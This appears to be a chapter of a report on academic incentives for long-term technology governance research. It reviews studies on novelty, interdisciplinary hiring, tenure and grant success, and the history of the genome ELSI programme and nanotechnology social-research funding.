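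An article that cited both immunology and international law journals would probably count as novel on this measure. Even if Brandt, the political scientist with a three-year contract, published such an article in her first month, she might still have to apply for her next job before it overtook more conventional work.

Novel articles also tended to appear in less prominent journals, with an average impact factor (a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles) 18% lower for highly novel papers than for comparable ones. When novel articles did become highly cited, the citations tended to come from outside the author's field. This matters because a political science department will mostly ask political scientists what they think of Brandt. The journal *Research Policy* published Wang and colleagues' full study in 2017.

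A new combination of journals in a reference list is only a rough sign of an original idea, and could also result from carelessness. Citations are likewise only a rough sign of a paper's value. The study is therefore good evidence that papers with unusual combinations take longer to gain recognition, but it can't show how many of them deserved it sooner.

### Whether taking a risk pays

Delay would matter less if risky subjects brought enough extra credit to make up for it. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans examined whether they do in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013). They built a network from the chemicals listed for about 6.5 million article abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever they appeared in the same article. They could then tell whether a new article repeated known links, connected familiar chemicals for the first time or introduced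 a chemical nobody had studied before.

Between 1983 and 2008, about 86% of the links between chemicals in published articles repeated known ones, 12% joined familiar chemicals in a new way, and 2% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of possible new links for every known one rose from 22 to 188. Many of those links would have been pointless to study, but Foster and colleagues conclude that chemists were still missing real opportunities.

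Riskier articles earned more citations. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.4 citations on average, those with a new link 11.0 and those with a new chemical 12.9. But a risky project is also more likely to produce nothing publishable. A project on a new chemical can expect to match a conventional project's citations only if it is at least 65% as likely to succeed (8.38 ÷ 12.90). For a project on a new link, the figure is 76%. Foster and colleagues think the real odds are worse, so a chemist who wants citations should usually choose conventional projects. However, they had no data on failed projects, so their view of the odds is a judgement.

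Foster and colleagues suggest that chemists still take some risks in the hope of fame. Winners of 137 different prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than other authors had. Winners of the most elite prizes had also made more new links between chemicals in the same cluster, which is roughly a subfield. Foster and colleagues think such links attract attention because an established community is already there to notice them. That is discouraging for long-term governance research, which often connects fields whose members do not read each other's work. It also has few prizes comparable to a Nobel, so researchers who take the risk have less to gain.

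### Interdisciplinary papers at journals

An article has to get into a journal before it can gather citations. Academics often complain that journals are reluctant to publish interdisciplinary research, which draws on the methods or literature of more than one discipline. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) tested this in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, using the peer review records of 128,950 science and technology manuscripts, including rejected ones, which most studies of publishing leave out.

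One study separately measured the variety of disciplines in manuscripts' references and in their titles and abstracts. Manuscripts with more varied references were more likely to be accepted. Those with more varied topics were less likely to be accepted, unless their references were varied too. Interdisciplinary journals were more favourable to both kinds of variety.

The complaint is only partly right. Reviewers may welcome evidence from other fields but want a familiar question, and they may distrust authors who take on a second subject without reading much about it. Brandt's best chance might be to ask a question that political scientists already discuss, such as when states obey treaties, and use immunology to answer it. The article will then reach fewer immunologists, and the danger from mirror bacteria may become a case study in an article about something else. These findings are associations,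 though, and better-read authors may simply write better papers.

Rejections probably matter less to people with established careers. *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research*, a survey with 164 respondents, found that mid-career and established researchers had more rejections overall than doctoral researchers but still rated the review process more highly. Doctoral researchers had good success rates with interdisciplinary papers they had co-authored, yet rated the experience as neutral. The numbers are too small to prove much, but a doctoral student with a year of funding left has more reason to mind a six-month wait than a professor does.

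### Credit for policy reports and advice

Much of the useful work in this field never becomes a journal article. Cook and Vaupel's liquor tax memo was not publishable, and a briefing for an official on mirror life usually wouldn't be either. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how academics in a neighbouring field deal with this problem. They interviewed 26 researchers who develop AI systems with charities, hospitals and public agencies between March and August 2025, and also drew on their own projects.

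Interviewees said that getting a system into use could take months of engineering and fieldwork with no clear route to a paper. One pointed out that a doctoral student's peers could meanwhile publish about three papers a year. Another recalled having to "smuggle" practical work into a conventional AI paper as an application, after adding improvements to the method that "really were not that useful". One member of the research team had included trivial mathematical theorems to satisfy traditional reviewers. Both still did their work, but to get academic credit for it they spent time on additions they thought had little value.

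Academic incentives also affected the organisations researchers wanted to help. One interviewee said partners were wary because "you just come and get a paper, and then you're gone". A government official might reasonably feel the same about an academic who wants a meeting on AI treaties.

Majumdar and colleagues mostly interviewed academics in richer countries who had stayed and published in the field. People who gave up might have described stronger pressure, while those who volunteered may have been especially keen to complain. The interviews show how the pressure works but don't measure how many projects it has prevented.

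American universities usually count policy advice as service, which carries less weight than research. A report may appear on a CV, but the main citation databases cover mostly journals, books and conference papers. Even if a think tank's report relies heavily on a researcher's work, her citation count in those databases may not change.

Britain gives policy work more formal credit through the REF's impact case studies. Assessors judge how far a change outside academia reached and how much it mattered, so they give no credit for good advice that everyone ignored. In the 2021 round, universities could also submit reports written for outside bodies as research in their own right. Assessors marked these for originality, significance and rigour, as they did articles.

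This system suits long-term governance research in one respect. A new law counts as impact when a parliament passes it, even if the disaster it is meant to prevent is forty years away, so researchers can earn credit before anyone knows whether they were right. But a university can earn the same credit for persuading a government to adopt a useless policy.

The REF also gives individual researchers less incentive to pursue impact than impact's share of the score suggests, because the score and the money go to the university. A department of 50 people needs only four case studies, so most of its staff can ignore policy. Someone who has already influenced a law becomes valuable to the department, but a junior researcher deciding whether to spend a year advising officials can't know whether the work will produce one of the four case studies.

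### AI-assisted papers and publication counts

AI tools have recently made papers much quicker to write, which weakens the usual case for counting them. A long list of papers used to show that a researcher had at least worked many hours, but it is now weaker evidence of that.

Hiring committees could respond by reading candidates' work more carefully, which would help someone with a few unusual articles. They could also rely more on journal names, which is quicker, but that would favour conventional work, since novel articles tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors.

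### The case for the credit system

Some academics would say that it should be hard to earn credit for this research. Inventing a claim about a danger that threatens everybody in 2070 takes much less work than checking it. If credit goes only to results that other people can examine, researchers have a reason to provide evidence. On this view, a subject that earns little credit may not have produced many results yet.

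Credit also encourages habits that let researchers check each other's work. Heesen's *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* uses a game-theoretic model to show that scientists who want only credit will often share their results widely and voluntarily. *Economic Approaches to Understanding Scientific Norms* (2011) compares Strevens's defence of the priority rule with an account by Max Albert, who uses similar economic reasoning to explain why high methodological standards are common in science. A field that relied on confidential briefings and private forecasts would lose some of these benefits.

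The existing system does not reliably reward only sound work. Romero points out that scientists gain priority when a journal publishes their result, and reviewers check the method without repeating the experiment. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one, participants better remembered the words they would practise only after the test. The paper satisfied two editors and four reviewers at a leading journal, and Romero says it had no methodological flaws by the standards of psychology.

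Bem's paper was an extreme case, but many ordinary results have failed too. Romero reports that only about 39% of the published psychology findings in one large project held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with 11% of them. Other scientists had cited the papers that failed about as often as the ones that held up.

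These failures came to light because other researchers could repeat the experiments. That supports the defence's case for checkable work, but it weakens the claim that publications and citations identify such work. Bem's claim was far stranger than most in long-term governance research, yet a leading journal published it because it came in a form that reviewers knew how to assess. A careful study of who should control mirror bacteria may have more trouble getting published, since few reviewers know how to judge one.

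## Hiring, tenure and interdisciplinary careers

Slow or uncertain credit does the most harm early in a career, when an academic must win a first post and then tenure on only a few years of work. Several large studies follow American academics through these stages. None is about technology governance, but they measure how interdisciplinary researchers fare, and most research on long-term governance is interdisciplinary.

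### From the doctorate to a first post

Interdisciplinary doctorates have become common in the United States. *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes* (Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues, 2020) uses a government survey that asks new PhDs whether their dissertation had a second field. About 27% named one in 2001–2005, and about 40% did in 2011–2016. Graduates who named a second field had an average salary of $59,666 for the year after the doctorate, about 6% less than the $63,673 average for those with a single field.

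Most of the gap came from people who combined two closely related fields, such as civil and mechanical engineering. They earned about $57,000 on average, while people who combined distant fields, such as robotics and economics, earned almost as much as single-field graduates. One reason is that 52% of people with two close fields, compared with 41% of single-field graduates, took postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs with fairly low pay. The gap shrank when Kniffin and colleagues compared people in similar fields and types of job.

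The penalty also depended on the graduate's main field. Social scientists who added a distant field (immunology for a political scientist, for example) earned about $4,700 less than their single-field peers, but humanities graduates who did so (computing for a philosopher, for example) earned about $3,300 more than theirs. These are raw averages of one year's pay, which is a poor guide to a career.

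Academic hiring is a better test of how departments treat such people. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, studied 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then got tenure-track posts, meaning posts that lead to a tenure decision. They scored each person's doctoral papers by the disciplines of the work they cited:

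interdisciplinarity = 1 − sum over all i and j of (similarity of disciplines i and j × share of references in i × share of references in j)

A discipline has a similarity of 1 with itself. Suppose half of a paper's references are to political science and half to law, and the similarity between the two is 0.6. The score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.20. If law is replaced by immunology, which has a similarity of 0.1 with political science, the score rises to 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.025) = 0.45. The similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 are invented, but a score of 0.45 was roughly the average for new professors at most universities.

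At the top 20% of universities the average was lower. In the social sciences, each extra 0.1 on the score was associated with 10.5% lower odds of a post at a university in the top 5%. If somebody with a score of 0.20 had a 10% chance of such a post, an otherwise similar person with a score of 0.45 would have a chance of about 8%. The penalty was similar in the physical and life sciences, but not in mathematics and computing.

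The penalty fell mainly on people who applied within their own field. Those who moved to a different field lost little or nothing for having done broad doctoral research. Zheng and colleagues suggest that departments favour candidates whose work resembles their own. Professors at top universities tended to have narrower research, and departments full of narrow researchers tended to hire more of them. This pattern may disadvantage women, whose doctoral research was slightly more interdisciplinary on average.

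New professors with broad doctoral research published more than their peers over the next ten years, which suggests that top departments were missing some productive people. But a department that distrusts broad candidates may hire only the exceptional ones, who would outperform their colleagues even if the average broad candidate would not.

### Who is still publishing after eight years

Many people with doctorates never get a tenure-track post, so it also matters who leaves. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They scored each article by the share of its references that fell outside its main discipline, and ranked people by the scores of the articles they published around the time of their dissertation. They treated a publishing career as over once someone had gone five years without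 a paper.

Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers, a group of about 1,500 people, had stopped publishing by year eight. Among researchers in the middle of the range, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped earlier than those in the middle, so moderate breadth went with the longest publishing careers.

Other researchers were paying attention to interdisciplinary work. Articles that cited nothing outside their own discipline were 18 percentage points more likely to be among the least-cited quarter. Most departures came when researchers were moving into faculty posts or approaching tenure, which is consistent with difficulty getting hired or promoted.

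Berkes and colleagues had data only on publications, so they couldn't distinguish a researcher who left for a good job in a company or government agency from one who couldn't find work. This would be a serious problem in a study of technology governance, since someone who stops publishing to advise a health ministry on mirror life may be doing work the field needs.

Among the people who stayed, those who had started out more interdisciplinary than average narrowed their research in the first few years after the doctorate, while those who had started in a single discipline broadened theirs. The broadening was larger, and it accounted for most of the overall increase in interdisciplinarity in biomedical research.

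This suggests that it is safer to get established in a discipline first and branch out later. Stanford's HEEH lab, an interdisciplinary research group, gives its students similar advice in *Life Advice for Prospective Scientists*. It tells them to aim for a particular discipline, such as anthropology or geography, because they will still be eligible for jobs in interdisciplinary departments. But Berkes and colleagues found that people who started in one discipline gained slightly less from interdisciplinary papers than people who had done interdisciplinary work from the beginning. Someone who waits ten years to study the governance of AI will also have missed the decisions made in that time.

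### Crossing a label and crossing a subject

Another large study seems much more encouraging. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore linked the doctorates and jobs of 107,039 American professors in 116 fields between 2011 and 2023, and found that 37% had a doctorate from a different field than the one that hired them. These professors took an average of 1.8 years longer to get a tenure-track post, reaching it about seven years after the doctorate. Over the next five years, they published 6.3% more papers than comparable colleagues who had stayed in their field.

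Because there are 116 fields, some of these moves are between closely related ones, such as from biological sciences to biomedical sciences. When Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore grouped the fields into ten broad domains, only 17% of professors had moved from one domain to another.

They also compared what each person wrote before and after being hired with typical research in their old and new fields. Of the people who changed field, 77.5% did not change topic. About 43% had already been working on their new field's topics before they were hired, and 34.5% kept working on their old field's topics after they moved. Another 20% switched topics.

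Among people who changed field, those who kept their topics published 17% to 22% more than colleagues who had not changed field. Those who switched topics published 3% to 5% less, which could be due to chance. Given the sizes of the groups, these figures can't average out to the overall figure of 6.3%, so they are better evidence of who gained than of how much they gained.

Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore were therefore mostly studying people who moved to a field with a different name, while Berkes and colleagues studied people whose work combined different subjects. A computer scientist who studies privacy and takes a job in an information science department belongs to the first group. Brandt, the political scientist who works on mirror bacteria, belongs to the second, even if she never leaves political science. Moving to a field with a different name seems to cause some delay but little other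 harm, while combining distant subjects looks riskier.

Zheng and colleagues' results fit this distinction, because broad research counted against people in their own field but hardly at all when they moved to another. Departments may object more to candidates who differ from their current faculty than to breadth itself. If so, Brandt's publication list could hurt her in a political science department and help her in a school of public policy.

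The samples also differ in that Berkes and colleagues included people who never became professors, while Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore studied only people who had obtained a tenure-track post. If ten people tried to change field and one succeeded, the second study would include only that one. Changing field therefore probably sets people back by more than 1.8 years. Someone on two- or three-year contracts, like most researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, would need about three in a row to cover even seven years.

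Departments also differ greatly in how many outsiders they hire. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's figures for the fields closest to technology governance are:

| Field | Professors in the sample | Share with a doctorate from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Political science | 2,022 | 18% |
| Economics | 2,139 | 22% |
| Philosophy | 986 | 23% |
| Computer science | 4,642 | 28% |
| Public policy | 762 | 81% |
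| International affairs | 489 | 96% |

Public policy and international affairs together hired roughly three times as many people from other fields as political science did, despite having far fewer posts. This is partly because they train few academics themselves. Doctoral programmes in international affairs produced only 121 professors, so at least three-quarters of the field's 489 must have trained elsewhere. Many of those hired from outside were probably political scientists or economists doing fairly ordinary work in their own disciplines. Still, these schools are used to judging candidates with different training, and Brandt would be sensible to apply to them.

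### The years around tenure

Interdisciplinary work can leave researchers with fewer publications when they come up for tenure. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a 2015 draft of an article published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied scientists at American research centres and found that interdisciplinary researchers attracted more citations but published fewer papers. Leahey later described the sample as almost 900 scientists and 30,000 of their articles.

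Peer review was a smaller part of the problem than the team had expected. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) traces most of the lost productivity to the planning and research stages, when people have to learn unfamiliar ideas and methods and make themselves understood to colleagues from other fields. Brandt would face these difficulties before she had anything to send to a journal.

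This doesn't necessarily conflict with the higher output that the two hiring studies found. Leahey and colleagues measured how much output researchers lose by doing interdisciplinary work, while Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore looked mostly at people who had changed departments and kept their topics. Zheng and colleagues measured doctoral research, so the people in their study may have done the hardest learning before they became professors.

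Publishing fewer papers is particularly damaging before tenure, because other academics publish most then. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. Output rose steeply and usually peaked in the year before tenure. It then stayed high in laboratory sciences but fell in political science, economics, sociology, mathematics and business.

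Tripodi and colleagues also found that after tenure, the share of academics' papers that were highly cited fell and the share that were novel rose. They counted a paper as highly cited if it was among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year, and as novel if it drew on unusual combinations of earlier work. About two-thirds of academics took up at least one new topic, but almost all of them kept at least one old topic. Their papers on new topics did better than their later papers on old ones.

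Highly cited papers may have declined partly because novel work is slow to gain recognition. The rest of the decline may be because academics with secure jobs take more risks and fail more often, as supporters of tenure would hope.

### Whether tenure causes the change

Fairly good evidence connects the change in output to tenure and not simply to age. Tripodi and colleagues found the same break whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate. They found no sharp change among graduates of similar doctoral programmes who had not received tenure, had moved to Europe or had joined government laboratories.

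Departments tend to promote people who have just had a productive period. People picked at a high point often do less well afterwards, whether or not promotion changes their behaviour. The comparison groups can't fully rule this out, because their members were not selected at a similar peak.

The rise in novelty is harder to attribute to tenure, because it was gradual, with no obvious break in the tenure year. More experience, bigger grants or a wider circle of collaborators might have produced it. In Berkes and colleagues' study, biomedical researchers who began in one discipline were also broadening their work within a few years of the doctorate, before most of them could have had tenure.

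Tripodi and colleagues say that their results do not establish cause. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), though, Tripodi argues that organisations wanting innovation should offer "a certain degree of security". That advice is reasonable, but it goes further than the data. Everyone in the main sample eventually got tenure, so the study can't show what people who didn't get it would have done with a permanent job. It also can't show whether academics would choose riskier subjects if they got permanent posts at 30 instead of 40, which a university trying to encourage long-term research would most want to know.

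### How far the results carry over

These studies are all American, and their exact figures should not be applied to people who study technology governance. Biomedical researchers often need laboratories, large teams and federal grants, so their eight-year figure could easily be wrong for someone who writes about treaties. The studies by Zheng et al. and Tripodi et al. left out the humanities, and therefore most philosophers, although philosophy has been an important field for research on existential risk. British academics don't go through the same tenure decision, so the sharp peak in output just before tenure may not occur in Britain.

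Many of the field's researchers would not appear in these samples. A study of tenure-track professors leaves out, for example, someone who spends six years on fixed-term contracts at a centre and then joins a think tank.

The tendency of departments to hire people like themselves probably generalizes better than the numbers do. Zheng and colleagues found it across several broad fields, and it was strongest in the social sciences, where many governance researchers would need to find posts. This implies that a researcher's prospects depend heavily on how one department views their work. An economist who studies the effects of AI on wages can be judged as an economist, but Brandt, a political scientist who works on mirror bacteria, is at greater risk because her colleagues may not see why she needed to learn immunology.

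### Cluster hiring and joint appointments

Universities have tried to get around departmental caution by hiring in clusters. A university chooses a theme, such as climate or neuroscience, and recruits a group to work on it, typically three to eight people. At least 84 American universities have done this. Cluster hiring resembles Kitcher's idea of moving a group into a neglected area together.

Bloom, Curran and Brint, in *Interdisciplinary Cluster Hiring Initiatives in U.S. Research Universities*, surveyed 199 academics hired through cluster initiatives at 20 universities. About 60% said their cluster had no agreed research agenda. A similar share spent less than a tenth of their research time working with other members, and 23% spent none. Of the ten clusters they examined more closely, only one was fairly cohesive. In six, one or two people got most of the benefit, and the other three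 had barely functioned.

Cluster members usually belonged to different departments, which still controlled their tenure. A member of a materials science cluster said of the others, "They all try to fit themselves to the assigned department to survive." Bloom and colleagues also cite earlier research at Stanford, which found some evidence that academics hired into interdisciplinary teams got tenure less often than those hired in the usual way. Moving ten people at once doesn't help much if people outside the group later vote on each member's tenure separately.

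Most respondents (56%) agreed that joining a cluster had improved their career, and members were happier with the collaboration when the cluster had a shared agenda and someone who could explain one discipline to another. However, only 39% of those invited gave usable answers, and the study had no comparison group of similar academics hired normally. Bloom and colleagues conclude in Times Higher Education's *US ‘cluster hiring’ failing to meet promise, says study* that current programmes might not be the most effective way to get the collaboration that leads to breakthroughs.

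A two-year study of cluster hiring at six universities may provide better evidence. Heather McCambly and two colleagues began it in August 2024 because little was known about the wider effects of such hiring, according to the University of Pittsburgh School of Education.

Joint appointments address divided loyalty more directly. A centre and a department share the cost of a post and agree in advance what the person owes to each. One large public university covered in Bloom and colleagues' interviews made all its cluster hires this way, with written agreements. A joint appointment is an obvious way for a centre that cannot grant tenure to keep someone permanently.

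The evidence for joint appointments is much thinner than for clusters. The university's vice president for research explained what the agreements were for, but Bloom and colleagues did not measure whether people hired under them were more likely to get tenure. A junior academic may also end up with two sets of meetings and expectations. An agreement would help Brandt most if it committed the political science department to counting her work on mirror bacteria as research. If it only divided her time, the tenure vote would be as uncertain as before.

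### Changing the promotion criteria

Departments could also change what they count towards tenure and promotion. Klein and Falk-Krzesinski (2017), in *Interdisciplinary and collaborative work*, compiled a table of recommendations from research and model policies on promoting people who work across disciplines. The Association for Interdisciplinary Studies, a professional body for such academics, has written its own criteria, the *AIS Tenure and Promotion Guidelines* (2016). It asks candidates to document how they have integrated different fields, not just drawn on them, through publications, conference papers, courses or new programmes.

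This is a useful standard for work on technology governance. Brandt might meet it by showing that how fast mirror bacteria could spread determines how quickly an inspector would need to act, and then designing the treaty around that. Separate chapters on infection and treaties would not meet it.

Even if a department revises its tenure criteria to credit interdisciplinary work, assessors still have to agree on whether a candidate has done it well. The systematic review *Pathways for assessing interdisciplinarity* found less progress in evaluating interdisciplinary work than in other areas, and continuing disagreement about what counts as good work. A department could therefore adopt new criteria and still make the same decisions. There is little sign so far that revised criteria have changed who gets tenure.

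Interdisciplinary careers are difficult partly because the people who encourage interdisciplinary research often do not decide on promotions. Milligan, in *Interdisciplinary scholarship needs to be normalized within professions*, points out that university administrators fund such research and help to run it but have almost no power over tenure decisions. He wants the professions themselves to treat interdisciplinary research as normal, which no single university can bring about.

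Palissery (2026), in *Modernizing Academic Appointment and Advancement*, reports on a November 2025 meeting that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences helped to organise. Participants agreed that academics would have to lead any real change, with steady support from university leaders. Some wanted to abolish tenure to encourage more creative research, while others feared that abolition would threaten academic freedom. Tripodi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about abolition, since academics in their study did more novel work after tenure, even if tenure was not the cause.

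The meeting also produced a cheaper proposal, that universities set clear expectations for new hires early and help them plan their work accordingly. This would not make a department value research on mirror bacteria, but Brandt would know in her first year whether her articles with an immunologist would count, while she still had time to write something else or look for another job.

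## Public funding for the study of technology's consequences

Governments can make work like Brandt's easier by paying for it, since even a cautious department may welcome a researcher who brings her own grant. They run open competitions for project grants, reserve part of a technology programme's budget for studying the technology's effects, and occasionally fund a permanent institute. These arrangements differ in who judges the research, how long it can last and how freely researchers can criticise the technology.

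### Grant competitions and interdisciplinary proposals

Most academics who want public money apply for a project grant, and proposals that cross disciplines are less likely to be funded. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme is a good test because it runs a single national competition each year across all disciplines, and the council supplied data on both rejected and successful proposals.

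Applicants chose from a list of 1,238 research fields and stated what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues arranged the fields in a tree, much as biologists arrange species, and gave each proposal a score between 0 and 1. A project in a single field scored 0, and one split evenly between very distant fields scored close to 1. The line they fitted to the results was:

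chance of funding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

This works out to a 20.5% chance of a grant for a score of 0, 17.4% for a score of 0.5 and 14.7% for a score of 1. The difference matters more to someone who has to keep applying. If each attempt is independent, three applications give about a 50% chance of at least one grant at a score of 0 and a 38% chance at a score of 1.

The gap remained when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the proposal's main field, the university and the number of investigators. It appeared in nearly every field, so averaging between well-funded and poorly funded fields can't fully explain it. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suspects that reviewers trained in one discipline are poorly equipped to judge how a project will combine several. But Bromham and colleagues had no separate measure of quality. They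 accept that interdisciplinary proposals may be less focused or weaker on average, so the council may have been right to reject some of them.

British grant records look more encouraging. They cover 44,419 projects that the seven disciplinary research councils funded between 2006 and 2018. In 709 pairs of researchers with similar records up to 2010, one member had won grants from at least two councils and the other from only one. From 2011 to 2018, the researchers funded by at least two councils won more grants and more money.

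Both results can be true, because the Australian figures measure the success of individual proposals, while the British ones track researchers over their careers. At the Australian success rates, a researcher with highly interdisciplinary proposals could win as many grants as a single-field colleague by submitting 39% more proposals. A researcher who can plausibly apply to both a medical council and a social science council has more competitions to enter. The British records leave out rejected proposals, so they can't show whether interdisciplinary researchers applied more often or became better at winning money.

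The researchers in the British records were also already past the hardest stage of a career. Most of the councils' schemes require project leaders to hold a permanent post, so the records miss anyone who left academia while looking for one. In a separate comparison of 958 pairs, papers from the researchers funded by several councils attracted fewer citations in their first five years. Brandt, on a three-year contract, would face the lower odds on each proposal and might have left before any later advantage arrived.

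### Longer and more forgiving grants

A short grant limits what a researcher can attempt, because she soon needs results for her next application. Under *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), the US National Human Genome Research Institute plans to fund large projects on the social effects of genetics for up to five years. Exploratory projects, including those meant to break new ground, will get only one to three years. Yet Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers pull ahead in citations only from their fourth year.

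In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied the effects of more patient funding. They compared life scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The HHMI scientists had renewable five-year terms, and HHMI tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles and more fixed goals, and were hard to renew after a failure.

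By one estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also led to 35% more papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before being appointed. The increase in flops suggests that the appointment itself had an effect, because if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to succeed, there is no obvious reason they would also have failed more often.

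However, HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets and a prestigious title, so the study can't isolate the effect of extra time. Its subjects were leading biologists, who might use a long grant very differently from a political scientist in her first job. A public funder that copied HHMI would also have to defend the extra failures to a legislature. The result is a good reason to try longer grants in technology governance, but it gives little idea of how much they would help.

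### Five per cent of the genome budget

A government can also spare this research from competing with other work for money by funding it from the technology's own budget. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Planners expected the project to cost about $3 billion over 15 years, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995). In October 1988 James Watson, who led the project at NIH, announced at a press conference that some of this money would pay for research on the project's social effects.

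Researchers call this work ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Its share of the NIH genome budget began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other main sponsor, set aside 3% of its genome budget after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing. Jean McEwen, who later directed the NIH programme, recalled that it started "almost as an afterthought" (NHGRI, 2014).

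The reserved funding grew along with genome research, from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18.9 million in 2016. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts it at $23.53 million in 2023. Lawyers, philosophers and sociologists could apply for this money without having to compete with geneticists. In 2020 the programme also spent about 18% of its budget on training people to enter the field, including three programmes for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

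Over 35 years the programme has funded more than 600 projects, according to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), and its researchers have written thousands of articles and books. Dolan and colleagues also credit the field with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how American employers and health insurers can use genetic data. Its findings informed a government advisory report that became part of the evidence in a Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, which had claimed patents on human genes. Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, and many other people lobbied for the 2008 law, so the programme's share of the credit is uncertain. But Congress passed that law 18 years after the programme began, far longer than a single three-year grant would have supported a researcher.

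Other countries copied the arrangement. In 2001, the Dutch government earmarked 4% (about €7.6 million) of a €189 million genomics budget, and Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes have set aside 2% to 5%. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council instead funded a network of genomics and society centres, which ran from 2002 to 2012. The Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* describes the American programme as the world's largest in bioethics at the time.

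### Whether the programme served the science

Critics have long argued that researchers paid out of a technology's budget will end up making the technology acceptable. Watson himself gave them some support. The legal scholar Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, reported him as saying he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Dolan and colleagues also cite observers who called the money an unavoidable political tax, which Watson paid so that the mapping could go ahead.

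The dispute became serious in 1996. Andrews's working group had set up task forces on privacy and insurance and was planning a book on behavioural genetics. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the book, and Andrews resigned over what she saw as interference. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had to be limited because it was not an independent commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to become autonomous and asked why the budget should not be split 50:50. By 1997 the group had stopped work, and later committees mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

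Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have ended the group because it was setting an agenda that NIH did not share, or that its policy work may simply have moved to other government committees, although few of those were fully independent of NIH either. Either way, the grants continued, so academics kept their research money but lost a body that could turn their findings into proposals.

The programme may have had a subtler influence on the questions that researchers asked. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) point out in *Too Little, Too Late?* that researchers studied the implications of genome science but not how the project chose its scientific agenda, or what science it ought to do. The programme had no formal way to feed findings back into those choices. They add that neither geneticists nor bioethicists tried to change this arrangement, because it protected the independence of both.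 An official review in 2000 similarly found few studies of the broader social implications of genetic knowledge.

Defenders reply that the programme did not simply endorse genetics. The case against gene patents challenged accepted practice at the time, and the 2008 law restricted what companies could do with genetic information. Dolan and colleagues also note that before the programme there was almost no literature on how to think about a new technology's social effects. They believe that agencies outside NIH should make national policy on genetics, but that requiring every ELSI project to prove it had changed policy would be a mistake.

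Some critics worry about the opposite fault, that researchers who must find implications will exaggerate speculative harms and turn the public against useful science. One programme can have both faults, since a researcher can be alarmist about how insurers might use a genetic test without ever asking whether anyone should develop the test.

The charge is fairest when it concerns the programme's scope. The programme let people criticise the uses of genetics but gave them little reason to ask which genetics research should happen at all. That is the main question for mirror life, and setting aside part of a mirror biology budget would be an awkward way to fund an answer.

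### Nanotechnology and the centres in Arizona and California

American officials had these criticisms in mind when they turned to nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. The National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2000 with $270 million of federal money, and its budget reached $961 million by 2004. Its founders promised research on social effects from the start. But Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that by early 2005 the National Science Foundation (NSF) had committed only about $10 million to this research, less than 0.4% of the roughly $2.7 billion the government had spent on nanotechnology.

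Hardly any academics had asked for this funding. Science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another, had almost ignored nanotechnology during the 1990s. Engineers, activists and science fiction writers had discussed its dangers instead, and at least 37 novels about it appeared between 1985 and 2000. Bennett and Sarewitz conclude that federal funding, rather than the technology itself, created the academic subject. This is encouraging for a government that wants to start a field quickly, but it also suggests that academics may leave when the funding ends.

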